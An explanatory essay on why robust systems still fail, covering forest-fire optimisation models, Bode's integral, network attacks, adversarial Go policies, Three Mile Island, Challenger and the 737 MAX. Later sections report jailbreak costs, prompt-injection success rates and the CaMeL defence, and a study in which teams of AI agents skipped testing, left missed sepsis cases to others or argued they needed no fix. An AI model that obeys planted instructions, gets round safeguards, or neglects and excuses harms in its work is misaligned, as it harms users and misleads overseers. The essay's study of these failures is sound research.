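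In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a pause in a lane of traffic shouldn't count as a minimal risk condition. A car that waits there for advice, in a way a human driver wouldn't, arguably doesn't belong in the category of vehicles that can manage without human help. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to release the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

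Floods pose the same problem. Waymo said that its car in Atlanta "encountered a flooded road and stopped" (Quartz, 2026). Stopping was better than driving into deeper water, but a stopped car may not stay safe for long if the water is rising. One passenger told the Atlanta newspaper that her car had got stuck while trying to pull over into a flooded church car park.

A safe stop therefore needs a suitable place, enough time to reach it, and someone to move the car if the place proves unsuitable. During the blackout, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Tow trucks and the company's roadside staff had to fetch about 60 cars. California has since required operators to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds, and Koopman has suggested disaster drills with city officials. These measures would help most in an earthquake,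 when there could be far more stranded cars, fewer passable roads and possibly no mobile network for sending the cars advice.

Waymo's main change to the cars was to make them request confirmation less often at dark junctions. This should reduce the number that stop in the road during the next blackout, but cars will also cross more dark junctions without a person checking. With 7,000 crossings in a day, even a one-in-1,000 chance of crossing at the wrong moment would produce about seven mistakes.

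## Why does protection against some hazards leave a system open to others?

Waymo's change for dark junctions exchanged one risk for another. Engineers often do this, sometimes without knowing it. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle studied systems that engineering or natural selection has tuned to perform well despite a known set of hazards. These systems withstand those hazards very well, but they can be extremely sensitive to design flaws and to hazards nobody planned for.

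### A forest planted for known sparks

Carlson and Doyle used a simple model of a forest to show how protection against some hazards leaves a system open to others. Each square of a grid either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square. If the square is empty, nothing burns. If it holds a tree, the fire destroys that tree and every other tree it can reach through neighbouring squares. The *yield* is the average share of the grid that still has trees after a spark.

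If a forester plants trees at random on a large grid, the yield at first rises with the number of trees. But once trees fill more than about 59% of the grid, a single connected cluster spreads across it. If that cluster covers a share P of the grid, a random spark has a chance P of hitting it and burning all of it, so the average loss is P². When trees fill 90% of the grid, nearly every tree belongs to the cluster, and the yield is only about 0.9 − 0.9², or 9%.

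A forester who chooses where to leave gaps can do much better. Carlson and Doyle's simulation used a 32-by-32 grid, with sparks more than a billion billion times as likely in the top left corner as in the bottom right. A program started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, always on the square that gave the highest expected yield, and reached yields above 90%. The squares it left empty formed firebreaks around compact patches of trees. These patches were small where sparks were common and large where sparks were rare.

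Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) calculated in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* that the best area for a patch is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the density of sparks. Where sparks are 100 times as dense, patches should therefore have about 1/22 the area.

Suppose that 99% of sparks fall in the left half of a forest. A near-optimal layout of firebreaks divides the left half into 100 equal patches and the right half into five. The same length of firebreak could instead divide the whole forest into 75 equal patches. The table shows the average share of the forest that one spark destroys.

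| Where sparks fall | Forest tuned to the left half | Forest of equal patches |
|---|---|---|
| 99% in the left half, as planned | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Evenly across the forest | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 99% in the right half | 9.9% | 1.3% |

Tuning more than halves the ordinary loss. But if the sparks move to the right half, the tuned forest loses over seven times as much as the one with equal patches. The tuned forest is also more sensitive to mistakes. A single tree growing in a firebreak can join two of its large patches, so that one spark burns a fifth of the forest, whereas one extra tree hardly ever matters in a randomly planted forest.

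Large fires occur even if the forecast is right and the firebreaks have no gaps. Newman and colleagues found that in the tuned forest, fires above a given size are only about 2.8 times as common as fires above twice that size. If fire sizes followed a bell curve, very large fires would be almost impossible. The model is not a good guide to real forests, where large fires are more common still, and Carlson and Doyle say they did not mean it to represent any particular system. But the model shows that a designer can create the conditions for rare disasters just by maximising average performance.

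### The price of caution

In *Complexity and robustness*, Carlson and Doyle (2002) describe this combination of intricate structure, robustness and fragility as inevitable in complex systems, not an accident of evolution or engineering. Even if some fragility is inevitable, a designer can choose how much to accept.

Newman and colleagues repeated the calculation for a forester who counts one huge fire as worse than many small ones with the same total loss. On a 128-by-128 grid, the yield fell only from 90.4% to 88.8%, and fires that destroyed the whole forest became impossible. The largest patches were considerably smaller, so Newman and colleagues expected gaps in the firebreaks and changes in the sparks to do less damage, but they did not test this. They also warned that caution could reduce the yield more in other systems.

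Even a small disadvantage can matter if competitors don't share it. *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2002) describes a simulation of 1,000 small forests that reproduced with random mutations and competed for space. Half of them, the "hares", were scored on how well they survived a single spark in each generation, and the other half, the "tortoises", on their average over every possible spark. Any forest whose yield fell below 40% died.

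The hares stopped maintaining firebreaks in the bottom right corner, where sparks were rare, and filled the space with trees. The hares outperformed the tortoises for long periods and took nearly all the available places, until a spark landed in that corner and killed almost all of them. They recovered only because the simulation always reserved 50 places for each type. Without reserved places, one type took over early, more or less by luck. Hares that took over eventually died out, while tortoises that took over survived indefinitely.

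The pattern of sparks never changed in this simulation. The hares failed because selection favored those that ignored a hazard that had always existed. A company that judges its engineers by last year's incidents could make the same mistake, although unlike a hare, it can read about failures at other companies.

### Bode's integral

In feedback control, engineers can calculate part of this trade-off exactly. A feedback controller, such as an autopilot, measures how far a system has strayed from its target and corrects it. The *sensitivity* S(ω) is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. If its size is below 1, feedback reduces the disturbance, and if it is above 1, feedback makes the disturbance worse. In the 1940s, the engineer Hendrik Bode showed that for many systems

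∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it hurts, and the two areas cancel. Engineers call this the *waterbed effect* because pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another.

Suppose an autopilot reduces the effect of gusts tenfold at every frequency up to one cycle per second. It will then amplify gusts at some higher frequencies. If its designers can spread the amplification evenly from one to eleven cycles per second, gusts in that range will have 26% more effect than they would without the autopilot. If they can spread it only from one to two cycles per second, gusts in that range will have ten times the effect. The amplification occurs because a correction takes time to act. If a gust reverses before the correction arrives, the correction pushes the aircraft in the same direction as the gust.

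The result requires the system to be *linear*, meaning that doubling a disturbance doubles the response, and its behaviour must not change over time. The system must also be stable with feedback. For the integral to equal zero, it must be stable without feedback too. If a machine would be unstable without feedback, such as a rocket balancing on its exhaust, the integral is positive, so feedback amplifies disturbances more in total than it reduces them.

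Finally, the trade-off holds only if the response around the feedback loop fades at least as fast as one over the square of the frequency at high frequencies. If it fades only as fast as one over the frequency, feedback can reduce disturbances at every frequency. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) relates the integral to how much faster the system responds with feedback than without it. Real machines have delays in their sensors and motors, so engineers can rarely escape the trade-off this way.

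A companion paper on digital controllers, also called *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019), mentions the control engineer Gunter Stein's description of the result as the conservation of "sensitivity dirt". A task group in the National Research Council's *Complex Systems* (2009) went further and extended this idea to every complex system, concluding that the drawbacks of robustness can never be eliminated, only moved to another part of the system.

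Bode's proof does not support such a general law, because it applies to linear systems, and forests, computer programs and cities are not linear. Nobody has found a quantity in them that stays constant as designers improve them. The task group also counted greater use of money and energy among the possible drawbacks of protection, so its claim allows a designer to add protection against one hazard without increasing any other. For example, storing a date in 64 bits instead of 32 uses a little more memory but creates no equivalent weakness. Some designs are worse than others against every hazard. The drawbacks of a safeguard are sometimes very small, so it helps to judge each one separately.

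### When someone chooses the spark

So far, the sparks have landed at random. A saboteur would start a fire in the largest patch. In the forest tuned to the left half, the average spark destroys 0.6% of the trees, but a saboteur can destroy 10% every time. Equal patches are the best defense against a saboteur because they make the largest patch as small as the firebreaks allow.

A low failure rate also gives software little protection against an attacker. Suppose a program fails on one input in a million. Someone who sends it ten ordinary requests a day would wait about 270 years, on average, for a failure. An attacker who can test 1,000 random inputs a second would find a failing input in about 17 minutes, on average, and could then use it repeatedly.

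An opponent seldom has to search at random. Suppose a program classifies a picture by adding half of its 10,000 pixel values and subtracting the other half. If noise shifts each pixel by one unit, up or down at random, the shifts mostly cancel and the total changes by about 100. An opponent who chooses the direction of each shift can make them all push the total the same way, changing it by 10,000. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why image classifiers that handle random noise well can fail after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call inputs altered this way *adversarial examples*.

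The difference between the effects of random and deliberate damage also depends on how a system's parts connect. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, links joined nodes at random, so most nodes had a similar number of links. The other, a *scale-free* network, grew one node at a time, and new nodes were more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produced a few highly connected *hubs* and many nodes with only a few links.

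Albert and colleagues removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. When they removed 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random, this average didn't change, because nearly all of those nodes had few links. When they removed the 5% with the most links, it doubled. In the random network, how they chose the nodes made little difference. They also tested a map of the Internet and a sample of about 326,000 web pages.

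| Network | Nodes removed at random | Most connected nodes removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Breaks up at about 28% | Breaks up at about 28% |
| Scale-free | Shrinks slowly, with no sudden break-up | Breaks up at about 18% |
| Internet | Main part survives high losses | Breaks up at about 3% |
| Sample of the web | Main part survives high losses | Breaks up at about 7% |

They concluded that the Internet tolerates random failures but is very vulnerable to an attack on its hubs.

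### Is the Internet built that way?

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues rejected this conclusion in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (2005). The number of links each node has does not show where the highly connected nodes are or what depends on them. Doyle and colleagues drew four small networks that had identical distributions of links per node but were otherwise quite different. In one, central hubs held the whole network together, while in another the most connected nodes were at the edge, where losing one would cut off only the users attached to it.

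Engineers have good reason to make the Internet resemble the second. A router can process only a limited amount of data per second, so it can have a few fast links or many slow ones. Long-distance cables are expensive, so engineers combine traffic from many users before sending it across the country. As a result, routers in the core have a few very fast links, and routers with many links are near the edge, where they connect homes and offices. Doyle and colleagues checked this against Abilene, an American academic network whose full design was public. Its backbone linked routers in 11 cities and had no hubs.

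They calculated that with realistic routers, their network modelled on Abilene could carry about 118 times as much traffic as the one with central hubs, because the hubs became bottlenecks. Even after losing several of its most important routers, the Abilene-like network outperformed the intact hub network. A sensible engineer would therefore not have built the hub network, which was the one so easy to attack.

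The two sides were partly describing different things. Albert and colleagues used a map of links between whole networks, such as those of companies and universities, while Doyle and colleagues wrote about individual routers. A large company's network may well have many links on such a map, but an attacker can't remove it by disabling one machine. The reply therefore refutes the idea that a few routers are critical, but it doesn't show that the calculation on the map was wrong.

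Doyle and colleagues argue that the Internet's real weakness is components that "fail on", meaning that they keep working but send harmful messages. The network copes well with routers that stop working, because its rules for routing data allow any component to disappear. Computer viruses, spam and floods of bogus requests all use the mechanisms that make the network so adaptable. Ariane 5's inertial units also did their damage by sending harmful messages. The fault would have been easier to recognise if they had gone silent.

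### A weak player that beats a champion

The board game Go is an unusually clear test of whether great skill protects an AI system from an opponent. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo did not learn during this training, so the second program could keep playing against the same version until it found a weakness.

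The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though human amateurs could easily beat it. It won by steering the game into unusual positions in which KataGo failed to detect that a large group of its own stones was in danger. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, so its training opponent had the same weakness and was unlikely to expose it.

People could exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. The method also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had never played. Switching to a different program might therefore have added little safety, as with the language models that give the same wrong answers.

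KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such games to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and several of the same researchers tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* For each defence, they trained new adversaries to look for remaining weaknesses.

| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the original attack | 91% |
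| Repeated rounds of training against new adversaries | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the original adversary, so they would have looked successful in a test that used only that adversary. Most of the effective new attacks were variations on the old one. KataGo had apparently learned in training how to handle particular positions but not the general principle, which a person can grasp after seeing a few examples.

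Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system, because the rules are fixed, every position is visible, and a program can practise against an opponent as often as its designers like. Yet the results show that a system can be better than every human on average and still lose almost every game to an opponent that has studied it. They don't prove that the weakness can't be fixed.

### Misuse of language models

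AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making biological weapons, and often add separate programs that block such requests or the answers to them. A *jailbreak* gets around these safeguards, and a *universal* jailbreak works for a wide range of requests. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can keep using it until the company notices, much as Pelrine could keep beating KataGo.

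Safeguards on AI models have improved. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The experts still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Several hours of expert work would deter a casual user but not a well-organised group.

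Results from July 2026 are better for some models. FAR.AI, a research organisation that also worked on the Go experiments, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the tests, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000, but the testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Costs differed more than a hundredfold, which suggests that the cheapest jailbreak cost about $140 or less.

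Defeating the two stronger models would cost at least $14,000. A wealthy attacker could spend far more, but might not need to. Having several models to choose from protects an ordinary user if one fails, but it also lets an attacker choose the weakest. If all four can give the same dangerous help, the two stronger models add almost no protection for the public until the other two improve.

### Planted instructions

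AI agents are also open to an attack called *prompt injection*. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads it may follow them as if they came from its user. This can happen even when the user has done nothing wrong, and the agent may have permission to send messages or spend money on the user's behalf.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute published tests of an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then developed new attacks for this model, and the best of those succeeded 81% of the time. The agent was the same in both cases, so the lower rate was mostly due to how little effort had gone into the earlier attacks.

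Attackers also benefit from persistence. In results that Anthropic published in November 2025, planted instructions succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.5 model about 5% of the time when an attacker had one attempt, 34% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks. It was one of the most resistant models at the time, and several newer ones have replaced it, so these numbers are a better guide to the value of repeated attempts than to the current risk.

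A safer approach is to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and limit the consequences. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described a system called CaMeL, which writes a plan based only on the user's request before it reads anything from outside. A web page or email can supply details for the plan, such as a date or an address, but can't add steps to it. Ordinary software outside the model also checks each action against rules about where information may go.

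On a standard set of tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with provable protection against the attacks it covers, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. That is a larger loss than the cautious forester accepted, though probably a reasonable one for an agent with access to a bank account. The guarantee depends on the quality of the rules, which somebody has to write in advance. It also doesn't cover false statements in an email, which the agent may repeat in its summary.

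## Why do accidents happen when no part is broken?

A system can also fail without an attacker, unusual conditions or a serious fault in any one part. Several small faults, each easy to handle separately, can combine in a way nobody expected. A system can be dangerous even when every part does what its designers specified. Researchers who study such accidents disagree about whether good organisation can prevent them.

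### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have, but a reactor still produces heat after shutdown and needs cooling. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, pressure then rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve stuck open, so cooling water escaped as steam. Control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed.

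In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (1981) explains why the operators misjudged the reactor's condition. After a valve failed in an earlier incident, the plant had added an indicator, but it showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed. No instrument measured the water level around the reactor core. Operators judged it from the level in a connected tank, which was rising even as the core lost water. They had learned never to let that tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency cooling. More than half of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and the average dose to people nearby was about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

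In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow (2001) counts four failures, one of them in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of the four on its own.

### Complexity and coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some systems will inevitably have accidents like this, however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they result from the system's structure.

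Perrow classified systems by two properties that make them vulnerable, complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are *complex* if parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot easily see or predict, as in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. An assembly line has *linear* interactions, because a fault in the middle has no unexpected effect near the end. A system is *tightly coupled* if its steps must follow quickly in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes. A university is loosely coupled, because a colleague can replace an absent teacher.

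| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

The dangerous systems, in the top right, combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Complex interactions make a fault hard to understand, and tight coupling lets it spread before anyone understands it. These systems also need two conflicting kinds of management. A central authority that can see the whole system must make fast decisions because of the tight coupling, but it must also let the people closest to unexpected interactions use their own judgment. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both, and recommended redesigning some of these systems, or abandoning the most dangerous.

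Extra safety devices are an unreliable remedy because each can interact with every part already in the system. A system of 20 parts contains 190 pairs. A 21st part adds 20 more pairs and 190 more groups of three. Most of these combinations never matter, but designers cannot test them all. At Chernobyl in 1986, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the disaster. New procedures can have the same drawback. After Three Mile Island, experts issued instructions to keep the emergency cooling running in similar accidents. Perrow reports that following these instructions proved dangerous at another plant several months later, so experts made them more like the old ones.

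There is stronger evidence that the accident at Three Mile Island was hard to understand at the time than there is for Perrow's view that it was unpreventable. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9% of capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wrote memos asking it to warn other plants, but the memos were still circulating within the company when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Perrow points out that utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year and that people can tell which warnings mattered only in hindsight, which helps to explain why this one got lost. But one letter to the operators might have prevented this accident, even if some other combination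 of faults would eventually have caused a different one.

### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control, a Californian electricity grid and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Researchers came to call these *high reliability organisations*.

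*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how an aircraft carrier uses cables to catch landing aircraft. Four engines control the cables, and the crew must set each one for the type of aircraft coming in. As many as a dozen people listen to the settings over the ship's communication channels, and most speak only if they notice something wrong. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 of these landings, which required about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting.

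The carriers seem to have found a way around Perrow's dilemma about management. The Navy has a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop everything on seeing a danger, and is not punished for being wrong. Rochlin and colleagues thought that even replacing almost the whole crew every 40 months or so helped, because constant training prevented complacency and newcomers questioned established routines. Air traffic controllers use a simpler method. They loosen the coupling by keeping aircraft miles apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake.

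The organisational theorist Karl Weick, with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, later described what such organisations have in common as "collective mindfulness". Their staff treat small anomalies as signs of a wider problem, and in an emergency they let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank.

These habits are expensive. When the Navy shortened one carrier's training by two weeks to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to the crew and equipment. An organisation can also be reliable at one job and not at another. The *Enterprise* had an excellent landing record but ran aground off San Diego around the time of the study. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, acknowledges that the units studied did not necessarily represent their whole organisations. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* reports a gap between the theory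 and actual practice in air traffic control.

### A comparison using nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. This history should have favoured high reliability theory, because no weapon had ever exploded by accident, the military could train and discipline its people intensively, and everybody understood the consequences of a mistake.

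Sagan found many close calls. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells one from the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. When the alert began, a missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test launch. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base, then launched the test missile on schedule, although Soviet observers could have mistaken the launch for an attack.

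In another case, a safeguard created a new danger. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If the base stopped transmitting, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had merely failed. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None of them produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, contact with both the radar and the bomber could have been lost at once, as it would have been in a Soviet attack, causing the kind of false alarm the bomber was there to prevent.

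Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained this history better. The close calls show that the safety record was less impressive than it looked. But a defender of high reliability theory can reply that people or equipment stopped each one before it became a disaster, and the comparison gives no agreed way to decide how many close calls would be too many.

Neither theory is easy to test. Any system with a constant yearly risk of an accident will eventually have one, so "inevitable" could mean once in ten years or once in 10,000, and normal accident theory gives no rate. In 1981 Perrow expected another 16 or so serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. That prediction is hard to check because near accidents are hard to count, though Three Mile Island is still the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power. Experts also disagree about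 which accidents fit the theory. Rochlin and colleagues thought Bhopal and Chernobyl met Perrow's criteria, but Perrow later attributed both to large, avoidable mistakes.

The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records. Without studying similar organisations that failed, they could not tell which habits had produced the success. A fairer test would compare many sites of the same type. Perrow cites one such attempt from 1999, in which Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker measured complexity and coupling at chemical plants and found support for normal accident theory.

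### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, who had tested the 27 student programs with John Knight, criticised both theories for confusing safety with reliability. The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 shows the difference. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief signal from its leg sensors as the legs unfolded. The software would have treated this as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. The sensors behaved as engineers expected, and the software met its written requirements, which did not mention the signal.

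In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats safety as a control problem. A system is safe if it stays within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident happens when nothing enforces those limits. Analysts first draw the *control structure*, a diagram of everyone and everything that keeps the system within its limits. For an airliner, it runs from the regulator to the manufacturer and airline, then to the pilots and automatic systems, and then to the moving parts of the aircraft. Commands go down this structure and feedback comes up. Each controller acts on a *process model*, its picture of the current situation, which may be wrong.

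Analysts then take each command and ask how it could be dangerous. Leveson's method lists four ways:

1. The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
2. The controller gives a command that creates a danger.
3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or continues too long.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX involved all four. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. In both cases a sensor gave a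 false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

The table draws on Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash (2019) and Ethiopia's preliminary report on the second crash (2019).

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing command | The Lion Air crew did not switch off the motor that MCAS was using to move the tail |
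| Dangerous command | MCAS pushed the nose down when the aircraft was not close to stalling |
| Wrong timing or order | The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor only after the tail had moved so far, and the aircraft was flying so fast, that they could not turn it back by hand |
| Wrong duration | Pilots on both flights raised the nose with commands too short to cancel what MCAS had done |

Three of these four actions were the pilots', and investigators who stopped there would blame them. Leveson's method requires analysts to ask why each action seemed reasonable at the time. The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. The false reading also set off several other warnings at once. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault and switched off the motor. Their written report did not mention this, so the next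 crew and the mechanics never learned of it.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS command. American accident investigators at the NTSB found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other warnings that a faulty sensor would cause. A US House committee reported in 2020 that, between the crashes, the regulator, the FAA, had estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA reminded pilots of the correct procedure and let the aircraft fly while Boeing revised the software, which in Leveson's terms was another missing command.

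Sorting an accident into these categories afterwards is much easier than finding the danger beforehand. Boeing had listed an unwanted MCAS command as a hazard, but its assumptions about pilots led it to underestimate the severity. A longer list of hazards would therefore not have been enough. The method's question about process models is probably more valuable, because it would have led an analyst to ask what pilots would see and believe when the sensor failed. Even then, somebody with the power to delay the aircraft would have had to act on the answer.

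### Years without an accident

A control structure can also weaken while nothing visibly goes wrong. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that managers look for cheaper ways to work and workers look for easier ones, and that both pressures move the organisation towards the limit of safe operation. People notice quickly if they go over budget, but they often cannot see the safety limit until they have crossed it.

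Several layers of protection can hide a gradual loss of safety. Suppose a plant has ten dangerous disturbances a year and three independent safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 times. An accident requires all three to fail, so the plant would have one every 100,000 years on average. If one safeguard stops working because staff no longer maintain it, the average falls to 1,000 years. If a second stops working too, it falls to ten years. Even then, the plant has about a 60% chance of going five years without an accident, and its managers could easily conclude that the neglected safeguards were unnecessary.

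The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something similar in the history of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, which were designed so that hot gas would never damage the rings. When engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. That made later damage seem normal, and slightly worse damage seem only slightly abnormal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. Those involved had mostly followed NASA's rules, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it.

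The launch took place in far colder weather than any before it, and cold made the rings less flexible. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching, but they could not prove it was unsafe. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found ring damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 at 19°C or above. The discussion before the launch had concentrated on the flights with damage, but the pattern is clear only when the undamaged flights are included.

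Drift is hard to distinguish from sensible learning while it is happening. The officials who relaxed the three-second limit on outages in the American air traffic project also lowered a standard, and they were probably right to do so. A reasonable test is whether past safe operation covers the conditions ahead. The shuttle's record covered warm launches fairly well but provided almost no evidence about launches near freezing.

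### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Researchers can run the same organisation hundreds of times when its members are AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues gave five of Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks, with each model working either as a single agent or as a team of copies.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, and the budget allowed only 14 treatments. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to miss. In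 the team version, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another.

Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On the second task, recommending news articles that would attract many readers but contain little misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. An operator could not have predicted a team's behaviour from how capable its model was, or from the team's results on the other task.

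To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, seen that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. The model also noted when agents left the problem to someone else or argued that it did not need fixing. With Mythos Preview, teams did less testing than single agents, discovered harm less often and were less likely to fix what they found. When the researchers adjusted statistically for these differences, the single agent's average advantage across the five models fell from 24 points to 4.

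This suggests that *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others, caused most of the gap. The researchers observed the behaviour but did not control it, so this is not proof. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the advantage only from 12 points to 10, so most of that gap must have another cause.

Code review did not consistently close the gap, whether it was done by the other agents, dedicated reviewers or the manager, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the whole system did not consistently close it either. The table shows by how many percentage points other changes raised the safety score above that of an ordinary team.

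| Change to the team | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 | 4 |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15 | 5 |
| One programmer as safety lead | 26 | 2 |
| Specification and safety lead together | 32 | 9 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 | 12 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect on the one model that Srinivasan and colleagues examined most closely. These scores measure caution, not overall quality, so a sepsis program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score at four times the budget.

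The results support some organisational theories better than others. As Perrow would expect, agents that each did their assigned work could together produce something dangerous. But this was not a normal accident in his sense, because the agents were under no great time pressure and running the finished program on the training data was enough to reveal the problem. The failure of the extra reviewers fits Sagan's argument that redundancy can make people take less care, because they think somebody else is checking.

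Everyone on an aircraft carrier is responsible for safety, but making every programmer responsible did not reliably help. Sailors practise together for months and can hear what is happening elsewhere on the ship, while each programmer worked on one module. High reliability theory may therefore still be right about carriers, but telling people that everyone is responsible does little without the training and communication that sailors have. Leveson's approach fits the sepsis results best. The safety lead was a controller with feedback from the whole system and the authority to correct it, and much of the improvement came from more testing and fixing.

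The experiment could not test Rasmussen's or Vaughan's ideas. Every run started from scratch, so no team had past successes that might have made it careless.

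## How long can AI agents work before they fail?

Engineers can plot the chance that a fuel pump still works against its hours of use. Researchers draw a similar curve for AI agents, which are AI models that work on a task over many steps by using tools and observing the results. Their curve shows the chance that an agent completes a task against the time a skilled person would need for it.

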